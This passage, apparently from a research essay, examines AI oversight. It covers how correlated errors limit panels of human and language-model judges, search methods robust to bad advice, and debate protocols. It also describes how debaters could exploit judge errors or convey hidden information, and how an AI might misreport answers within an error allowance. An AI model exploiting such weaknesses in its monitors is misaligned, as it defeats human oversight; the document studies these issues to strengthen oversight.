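Score each reviewer 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If everyone has the error rate p, each score has variance p(1 − p). Write r for the correlation between two reviewers' scores, which is zero if they err independently and one if they always err together. The variance of the sum of n scores contains n variances, plus n(n − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p) each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

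(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent reviewers, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of reviewers. With r = 0.3, nine reviewers count as about 2.6. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation counts as more than 3.3.

| Correlation (r) | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Upper limit |
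|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

### When the majority is wrong

The effective number describes how much a panel's average varies. It doesn't measure how often the majority is right, and it can make a majority vote look more accurate than it is. Suppose 10% of the questions are misleading. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of being wrong on a misleading question and a 10% chance on any other, and reviewers' errors are independent within each group of questions. The average error rate is then 16%, and r is 0.24.

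| Reviewers | Majority wrong on misleading questions | Majority wrong on other questions | Majority wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 87% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 10.0% |

Nine of these reviewers count as about three independent ones. Three independent reviewers with a 16% error rate would reach a wrong majority 6.9% of the time, but this panel does so 9.1% of the time. Adding reviewers beyond seven makes the panel slightly less accurate. On the misleading questions, each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, so Condorcet's theorem works in reverse and each additional pair of reviewers makes a wrong majority more likely.

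A different pattern of errors can have the same average and correlation but the opposite outcome. If reviewers were wrong 48% of the time on 24% of the questions and 5.9% of the time on the rest, p would still be 16% and r 0.24. A majority of several thousand reviewers would then almost always be right, because each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a related point, that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong together.

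Chen also found that all 67 language models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all of them would fail about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But no vote among these models could have scored above 94.8% on this test, since a vote can only choose an answer that at least one of them gave.

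The same mistake can occur in safety assessments that combine many results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all rely on one unproven assumption about how such systems behave. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence would produce far too much confidence.

### How alike are people's mistakes?

In the trial reported in *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (2020), 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. One screener missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and two together missed 2.5%. Two screeners would have missed 1.8% if their misses had been independent, so the correlation between their misses was only about 0.06. This estimate is uncertain because the difference between 2.5% and 1.8% is small.

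Screeners' wrong acceptances were much more correlated than their misses, so a second screener was good at finding relevant abstracts the first had missed but much worse at rejecting irrelevant ones the first had accepted. A single screener accepted 20.8% of the irrelevant abstracts, and at least one of two accepted 31.3%, so both must have accepted about 10.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about 4.3%. This implies a correlation of about 0.36.

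Breast screening shows a similar overlap in false alarms. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million English screenings in which two readers examined each set of X-rays. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. Among those in whom doctors found no cancer, the first reader had wanted further tests for 4.3% and the second for 3.9%. The published counts imply that both wanted further tests for about 2.4%. That figure would have been 0.17% if the readers had erred independently, so the correlation between their false alarms is about 0.56. Many of these decisions were reasonable, because harmless tissue can look like a tumour, but a second reader offers little protection against images that mislead everyone.

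Second readers find additional cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings, in which the first reader's decisions led to 616 detected cancers. The second reader sent another 612 women for tests, and 82 of them (about 13%) had cancer, compared with 21% of the women the first reader had selected. These counts leave out tumours that both readers missed, so they don't show how strongly the misses were correlated.

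### How alike are AI reviewers' mistakes?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other models, and often combine several to guard against one model's mistakes. How often two models agree is weak evidence of whether this works, because two models that err independently on 10% of yes-or-no questions already agree on 82% of them, the same rate at which Ana agrees with herself.

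In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) removed this effect by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they shared a company or an architecture, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they shared neither.

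This measure doesn't count how often two models are wrong on the same question, only whether they then choose the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both. It has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with the same accuracies that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The measure is zero when observed agreement equals expected agreement and one when the models always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers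 within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Both measures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. This is better for testing whether two models are unusually alike. But a measure used to predict whether a vote will help should not correct for tempting options, because if every model picks the same wrong option, the vote will be wrong too.

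Studies from 2026 calculate r directly by comparing the rate at which two judges are both wrong with the product of their individual error rates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error profiles would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly helped.

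*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of chatbot answers where the better one was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checked product labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
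| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel's judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but three of them were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. Some of the correlation between their errors could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the key were wrong and each judge independently made true errors on 5% of items, judges who correctly answered the items with a wrong key would all be marked wrong on them, and the measured correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key barely changed the result for the small models, but a few errors in the key matter less for those models because they make so many mistakes of their own.

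People seem to do better in Kohli's comparison, where ten human labels were worth four to six independent ones. The comparison favours people, though, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake most of them made counted as correct.

### Making reviewers' errors less alike

Giving reviewers different information addresses the problem Dietrich and List describe. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one AI model classified speakers at council meetings three times, with different input each time. The three versions were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate, and a majority vote among them was 87.7% accurate. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were not shared by either of the others. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, so varying one model's input achieved only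 a small part of the possible gain.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges with different training are less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But in Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.05, and among the strongest models Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were as correlated as judges from the same one. Differences in capability mattered more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Unequal error rates limit this correlation, but at these rates the limit is nearly 0.5, well above 0.07.

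*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found that a second reading by a sub-specialist generally changed many reports. This is weaker evidence that diversity among reviewers helps, since the sub-specialist may simply be more skilled.

Changing how AI judges review has helped little. Rewording Kohli's instructions or reversing the order of the labels left the correlation almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy. Larger changes, such as having one reviewer run the code while another reads it, might work better but were not tested in these experiments.

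Giving reviewers different incentives could also help. A reviewer paid for each fault found has reason to raise false alarms, while one paid for each item finished has reason to miss faults. None of these studies varied reviewers' incentives, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Reviewers can also avoid copying one another by answering before they see other verdicts. Suppose each reviewer would be right 90% of the time alone but copies the first verdict with probability c. If the first verdict is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.9(1 − c). This is above one half when c is below about 44%, so the majority of a large group can still overrule the mistake. If reviewers copy more often than that, the majority will almost always repeat the mistake.

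Cooper and colleagues found less copying than this. When the first reader wanted further tests after a woman's first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the first reader's verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Seeing the verdict thus turned about one in six disagreements into agreements. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, hiding the verdict made no difference.

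Hiding the verdict had no clear effect on the number of cancers found, perhaps because other readers settled disagreements. The comparison was not randomised, so centres that hid verdicts may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of screening without such arbitration, in which readers found 83% of cancers when verdicts were hidden and 76% when they were visible. Hiding them also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

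### Why a worse reviewer can add more

Dan and Eva are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently of each other, and need a third reviewer to settle their disagreements. Fay is wrong on only 9%, but Dan is wrong on all of those questions too. Gil is wrong on 30%, independently of everyone else.

Adding Gil to a panel with Dan and Eva helps more than adding Fay, even though Fay is much more accurate on her own. The third vote matters only on the 18% of questions where Dan and Eva disagree. Fay is right on 55% of these, because she nearly always repeats Dan's mistakes, while Gil is right on 70%. The majority is wrong 9.1% of the time with Fay, which is hardly better than Dan alone, and 6.4% of the time with Gil.

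Goel and colleagues found a similar advantage in training. They had small models label examples for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when its mistakes differed from the smaller model's, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy.

Mixed panels of AI judges have done less well than their effective numbers suggest. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because a panel of six can tie and the researchers counted ties as wrong. The three strongest judges alone scored 93.3%. On a separate set of 300 comparisons about safety, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best with 71.3%, but it got only seven more comparisons right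 than the five small models alone.

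## Which guarantees survive systematic errors?

Adding reviewers does little to correct mistakes that nearly all of them share. Some methods limit the damage from wrong answers without assuming that the errors are independent, but each relies on something else, such as a trustworthy final test or a cap on how many questions people get wrong.

### Alternating with an unguided search

The simplest method needs a reliable way to recognise a finished result. The program runs two searches side by side, taking one step of a search that the overseer guides, then one step of a search that ignores her, and so on. It stops as soon as either search produces a result that passes the test. If the guided search alone would take G steps and the unguided one U, the total is at most about

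2 × min(G, U).

Bad advice can therefore at most double the number of steps the search would take without an overseer, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. Good advice keeps most of its value, because the search takes at most twice as many steps as it would by following her alone. The program can also split its steps unevenly. If nine steps in ten follow the overseer, the total is at most about 1.1 times G and at most ten times U.

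*BO-Muse* (2023) applies this idea to the design of experiments. Each round tests one design suggested by a human expert and one suggested by the program, and the search converges on the best design whatever the expert suggests. The program also learns from the expert's experiments, so even a poor suggestion provides some information.

The method fails if the overseer is also the final test. In the earlier design example, 98% of the designs she accepts are bad, and an unguided search that stops at the first one she accepts does no better. Alternating limits how long it takes to find something she accepts, but not how often her acceptance is wrong. A proof checker or a laboratory measurement can replace her as the final test, but many tasks have no such test.

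### Treating advice as a prediction

Wrong advice can still shorten a search if it is close to the right answer. Suppose the developers of the content filter have a final test that shows whether a setting is the first one that is too lenient, but not where to look next if it isn't. Carla's answers lead to setting 520,000, but the right one is 500,000. Testing every setting from the strictest upwards would take 500,000 tests. Starting at 520,000 and working outwards in both directions takes about 40,000, and would have taken one if Carla had been right.

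Researchers who study algorithms with predictions judge a method by its consistency and its robustness. Consistency is how close the method's performance comes to the best possible when the prediction is right, and robustness is how bad its performance can get when the prediction is wrong.

In a standard problem, a searcher on a long road doesn't know whether the goal is to the left or the right. Without advice, the best fixed plan is to go one step right, return, go two steps left, return, go four steps right, and keep doubling. In the worst case, the goal is just beyond a turning point, and the searcher walks almost nine times the direct distance.

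Now suppose an adviser says "right". The table gives the worst-case length of the walk as a multiple of the direct distance.

| Plan | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advice and keep doubling | 9 | 9 |
| Go right, then equally far left, then four times as far each way, and so on | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Only go right | 1 | The searcher never arrives |

The middle plan is one example. *Competitive Search in the Line and the Star with Predictions* (2023) establishes the best possible trade-off for every worst-case limit of nine or more. *Search Games with Predictions* (2024) contrasts this kind of analysis with work on noisy queries, because the analysis makes no assumption about how likely the advice is to be right.

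### Predicting the distance to the goal

*Graph Searching with Predictions* (Banerjee, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2022) studies searches in a tree where every node carries a prediction of its distance from the goal. An overseer could supply these predictions by answering "how many more changes does this draft need?" Any prediction may be wrong by any amount. The program recognises the goal when it reaches it.

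Write d for the distance from the start to the goal, Δ for the largest number of neighbours any node has, and E for the number of nodes with wrong predictions. For any small constant δ, the program walks at most

d(1 + δ) + a constant × ΔE/δ.

In the simplest case, the program has the whole map and all the predictions from the start. For each node, it counts how many predictions would be wrong if that node were the goal. The count for the true goal is E. The program therefore visits nodes with low counts first, in batches with similar counts so that it doesn't keep crossing the tree.

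No method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose 100 paths, each 20 steps long, lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Every node's prediction points back through the start and down another path. Only the 20 predictions on the right path are wrong, but nothing distinguishes that path from the others. The program has to try about half of the paths and walks 2,000 steps on average, which equals ΔE.

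Banerjee and colleagues show that no similar guarantee is possible if nodes give only a direction to the goal, as with the permanently faulty pointers described earlier. In a binary tree 20 levels deep, 20 wrong pointers can hide the goal among a million leaves. Hiding it equally well with distances takes about a million wrong predictions, because the goal's position affects the correct distance at every node.

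This guarantee is useful only if the number of wrong predictions is small, and a low error rate may not be enough. That binary tree has about two million nodes, so an error rate of 1% means about 21,000 wrong predictions. A prediction that is off by one also counts the same as one that is off by a thousand. An overseer who always overestimates the number of changes a draft needs by one would be wrong every time, though her bias would be easy to correct.

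### Experts who advise on experiments

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good design when each test takes a lot of time or money. The program keeps a statistical model that estimates how well each design will perform, with a margin of uncertainty. It usually tests the design with the best optimistic estimate.

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, added an expert who labels proposed designs "accept" or "reject". The program builds a second model to predict these labels. In each round it picks an ordinary candidate and another that also takes the expert's opinions into account. It uses the expert-favoured candidate only if that candidate passes two checks:

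1. On an optimistic estimate, it must be at least as good as the best result the program can already count on.
2. The program's uncertainty about it must be at least 1/η of its uncertainty about the ordinary candidate. The default for η is 3.

The second check stops a confident but mistaken expert from keeping the search in a region the program already models well. If the candidate fails either check, the program tests the ordinary candidate instead. If it passes both, the program asks the expert for a label, unless it can already predict the answer well. The program tests the candidate if the expert accepts it and starts a new round if not.

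Xu and colleagues call their main result a no-harm guarantee. It limits regret, the total shortfall of all the tested designs compared with the best possible one. Even if the expert's labels are deliberately misleading, the upper limit on regret grows no faster than it would without an expert, apart from a constant factor. The paper gives this factor as (2 + η)/4, but that is below one when η is 1, which would mean that misleading labels lowered the limit. The steps of the proof give 1 + η, which is four at the default setting.

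The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the advice, but it depends on several assumptions about the experiments. The range of designs must be bounded, and results must vary smoothly from one design to the next, in a way the program's model can represent. Measurement errors must be independent and average zero. The assumption of random error therefore now applies to the measuring instrument instead of the expert. If Carla judged the test results, her shifted standard would mislead the program as before.

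A second guarantee is that the program asks the expert for labels less and less often. This one does depend on the expert, whose opinions must follow a fixed, smooth pattern. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may change their minds as results come in.

Both guarantees concern the long run. For a very smooth problem with four design variables, the upper bound on regret after T tests is on the order of √T × (log T)⁵. Ignoring constants, this is about 4,300 for 40 tests, but a search that lost one unit on every test would lose only 40 in total, so evidence about short searches has to come from experiments.

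In simulations with up to 40 tests, good advice sped up the search, while random or hostile advice left it about as fast as a search without an expert. Xu and colleagues also had four battery researchers label 50 random designs before the search. To compare methods fairly, they then used a model of those labels in place of the researchers.

On two familiar battery problems, the search with expert advice did better than every alternative. On two problems with newer materials, the researchers chose worse designs than random selection did. Methods designed to rely heavily on experts did poorly on these problems, but the advised search did as well as the one without advice. This is a good example of systematic error in real experts, because their knowledge led to poor choices across a whole type of problem.

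Methods that protect against bad advice may have weaker guarantees when the advice is good. Xu and colleagues describe a variant that excludes designs it predicts with high confidence the expert would reject. This variant has a better bound on regret if the expert is helpful, but it can exclude the best design if the expert is wrong about that design.

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) also uses "no-harm" in the long-run sense. Its method follows a set schedule that gradually reduces the influence of the expert's preferences, so bad advice does most of its harm early, but good advice also loses influence over time.

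### A debate that allows for the judge's mistakes

All of these methods need something other than the overseer to recognise or measure a good result. Debate is a proposal for tasks where only human judgement is available. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They break a complex claim into smaller ones and focus on one they disagree about, until the question is simple enough for the judge to decide. Ideally, the verdict matches the result of a much longer process in which people answer every small question.

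Some of the theory assumes that the judge errs at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a standard model in which the judge's answers are independent even when a question is repeated. In one version, the number of answers needed to settle a disputed step depends on K, a measure of how strongly small errors affect the outcome. When K is 1, settling the step takes about 20 million independent answers to the same question. Repetition would not correct a systematic error, because the judge would give the same wrong answer each time.

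Irving, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a different assumption in May 2025. People may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, and nobody needs to know which ones. The fraction is measured on some distribution of questions, μ, so common questions count for more than rare ones. Alice, one of the AI debaters, defends a claim and Bob attacks it, with one extra rule:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
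2. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors Bob could choose. The judge's real mistakes are one such set, so if a false claim depended on them, Bob could correct them and win.

In the content filter example, we ignore Carla's random slips and assume that every setting is equally common in μ. She is wrong on 2% of the settings, so we set ε to 2%. Alice first argues that the cut-off is 520,000 because a halving search ended there. That argument depends on only 20 answers, and Bob can defeat it by rewriting one of them.

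Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of answers. She could instead count the settings Carla finds acceptable, which gives the cut-off because the list is in order. Bob can change this count by at most 20,000 by rewriting 2% of the answers. Alice therefore wins if she claims only that the cut-off is between 500,000 and 540,000, a range that includes the true value. But if the developers had set ε at 1%, she could have won by claiming a range of 510,000 to 530,000, which excludes the true value.

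True claims can lose too if every argument for them is fragile, so a defeat for Alice doesn't show that her claim is false. Developers could hold a second debate on the opposite claim and treat the question as open if neither side can defend its position.

### Holding Bob to his choice

Bob's set is too large to write down because it specifies a decision for every possible question. But if he could decide during the debate, he could rewrite whichever answers hurt him and claim that he had chosen those questions in advance.

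Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. The program queries Cliff to find out whether a question is in Bob's set, then resets him to his saved state so that he can't adapt to the debate. Before the debate, the program also queries Cliff on questions drawn at random from μ to check that he rejects no more than a fraction ε of them. These checks require no human answers.

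This makes the game playable in principle, but Cliff must work out in advance which errors could matter anywhere in the argument. Irving suggests building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this. Different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so the program can't simply give each branch its own share of ε.

The guarantee also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters could consider only sets of errors they can describe efficiently. Irving expects some useful guarantee would remain, but isn't confident.

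### Which questions does ε cover?

A judge who errs on a fraction ε of questions from the natural distribution μ may err much more often in debates, because trained debaters could steer the judge towards strange questions. If no question is more than ten times as common in debates as under μ, the judge is wrong on at most a fraction 10ε of the questions that come up. When ε is 1%, that bound is 10%, but if some questions become 100 times as common, the judge could be wrong every time.

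Bob's rule protects against this when μ is the natural distribution. Strange questions have little weight in μ, so Bob can rewrite the answers to many of them, and Alice has to rely on familiar ones. But debates on new subjects may contain few familiar questions, and Alice might then be unable to win. Developers also may not know the natural distribution well enough to draw questions from it.

The induced distribution is easier to observe, but developers would have to justify assuming that people correctly answer nearly all of its questions, even though further training can change the mix of questions. Irving notes that the limit on human error remains an assumption with either distribution.

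### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, questioned how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving gave two partial answers. If μ is known and more time, expertise or teamwork makes people more accurate, developers can compare ordinary answers with more careful ones. They could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it slightly. Irving said this second option "isn't amazing".

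Comparing answers with careful ones can reveal mistakes that extra effort corrects, but not those that the careful team also makes. Tuning by usefulness finds the largest ε at which the results are still useful, but it doesn't measure human error, so people's real error rate may be higher. In the filter example, developers who wanted a narrow range might choose 1% and get a guarantee that fails.

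Wei Dai also asked which claims have arguments that can survive such errors. He replaced the human judge with an imaginary oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops, but can't prove it herself. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to this question, so Bob can change the oracle's answer for every one of them, and Alice loses even if the oracle itself never makes a mistake.

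Irving's reply didn't address this second objection, which seems the more serious. Specialised research questions may also be a tiny fraction of any broad distribution. A narrower distribution would give them more weight, but developers would then need evidence that people are accurate on those questions.

### Later work on arguments that tolerate errors

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system instead of two. It considers a long computation that consults people many times and whose result stays the same if any fraction ε of their answers change. In one of the paper's protocols, the AI system first commits to a full list of questions and answers, using cryptography that prevents later changes. It then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. A checker then picks entries at random and asks people those questions.

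The number of human checks needed is on the order of 1/ε, however long the list is. If more than 1% of the entries differ from what people would say, 299 random checks will find at least one such entry with 95% probability. So the protocol needs little human effort to confirm that the AI system reported people's answers faithfully enough.

People's mistakes count toward the same error allowance. If the result can withstand changes to 1% of the answers and people are wrong on 0.6% of them, the AI system can misreport at most 0.4%. These percentages refer to the questions used in the computation, so good performance on everyday questions isn't enough. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but this won't remove mistakes that people share.

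They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-system methods of this kind can't work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, a checker would have to verify them all.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to two debaters and adds a rule that fragile arguments lose automatically. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, he wins by showing that her argument is this fragile.

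The debate continues in the same way for the paper Bob picked, until it reaches a question for the judge. With sensitivity ρ, which is about 4 for the 66 papers, and d levels of argument, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

For five levels, a single debate has about a one in 1,000 chance of catching a false claim, so around 4,700 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Checking everything would take 9.5 billion human answers. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do better by more than a constant factor if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions.

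This partly answers Wei Dai's second question, because it shows that arguments that rest on a broad majority are sturdier than those that rest on a chain of essential steps. But the proof doesn't cover human error, because it treats the judge's answer to the final question as the truth. In the five-level example, wrong answers could overturn the top claim by flipping 17 of the 99 items at each level, which takes only 17⁵ of the 99⁵ final answers, or 0.015%. Random errors at a rate of 1% would almost never do this, but systematic errors could if they fell in the right places.

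The protocol also relies on a majority of sound papers being good evidence, which it may not be if the papers all share an untested assumption.

Holland and colleagues also warn that a debater can often choose among several honest ways of winning, and that this choice can convey information unrelated to the verdict. In their model, the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If it changes how the judge answers later questions, Irving's assumption, which requires people's errors to be fixed in advance, no longer holds.

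Neither new protocol lets a debater rewrite the judge's answers, and neither uses a saved copy like Cliff. Both support Irving's emphasis on arguments that tolerate errors, but they don't show that his protocol would work with real debaters and judges.

### What replaces independence

| Method | What it assumes instead of independent errors | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating guided and unguided search | A reliable test of finished results | At most about twice the cost of searching without an overseer |
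| Distance predictions, Banerjee and colleagues | The program recognises the goal | Extra cost in proportion to the number of wrong predictions |
| Expert labels on designs, Xu and colleagues | Unbiased measurements and a suitable model of the results | Long-run progress at the same rate as without the expert, up to a constant factor |
| Rewriting the judge's answers, Irving | People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of a known distribution | Under perfect play, Alice wins only with arguments that survive any such errors |
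| Spot checks on committed answers, Chen and colleagues | The result survives changes to any fraction ε of the answers | Verification with about 1/ε human checks |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit, Li and colleagues | The judge answers the final questions correctly, and the argument doesn't hinge on a few of them | A false claim is caught in at least one debate in ρᵈ |

A reliable final test lets the program reject Carla's cut-off even if no one suspected her of being too tolerant. Irving's protocol doesn't need such a test, but someone has to allow for an error rate of at least 2% before the debate begins.

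## What evidence would show that oversight still helps?

Critics of Irving's protocol asked how anyone could verify the share of questions that people get wrong. Testing whether a particular overseer improves a particular search is easier. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding when to deploy AI agents, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption.

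An overseer's speed and confidence are poor substitutes for that measurement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people check answers from an AI agent that browses the web. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new display. The study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is consistent with what Recchia and colleagues found when people researched a model's answers.

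### Comparing results with and without the overseer

An experiment can run the same search in three ways: with the overseer, without her, and with a stand-in who always approves the program's first choice. The difference between the first two results is the total benefit of oversight, and the difference between the first and third is the part that comes from her judgement. Suppose the program writes another draft each time it queries the overseer or the stand-in. It gets 60% of tasks right alone, 66% with the stand-in and 67% with the overseer. Oversight then adds seven percentage points, six from the extra drafts and one from her judgement.

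If the overseer only gives a final answer after seeing the machine's, someone who always agrees with the machine would score exactly what the machine scores alone. Many experiments don't compare the overseer's score with the machine's. They test only whether people do better with the machine's help than without it, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass that test by agreeing with a good machine.

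In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

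| People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
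| The better of the two, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall figure of −0.23 compares the combination of person and AI with whichever was better alone, so it doesn't quite measure the benefit of oversight, which is the improvement over the AI alone. Where the AI was better, −0.54 does measure that benefit, and it means that people made the AI's results worse on average. Where people were better, the combination beat the people, so it must have beaten the AI by even more.

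One group of researchers found that human involvement lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another, compared with the AI alone, even though the experiments had the same design and the AIs were equally accurate. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

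These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and shows the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Of the 451 experiments that compared people with AI to people alone, only 54 also tested the AI alone, so about seven in eight could not show whether the person added anything.

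Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the comparison doesn't show that dividing the work caused the difference. The automated analysis may also contain errors, since the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Studies from medicine give mixed results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with an AI system reached 82% to 85% accuracy in diagnosis, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' score with AI, so the trial shows neither a benefit from the clinicians' involvement nor clear harm. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that compared clinicians alone, AI alone and clinicians with AI, and found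 that clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a system that answered questions about facts, long documents and deception with either GPT-5-mini's answer or people's, depending on how confident each was. The system was 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have given 77.8% accuracy. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed the human answer.

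Experiments like these may underrate experienced overseers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people saw the AI's explanations without such feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). Where they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.3, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences could explain the gap. Such feedback is also hardest to provide on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is where oversight matters most.

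### When a decision hides its own outcome

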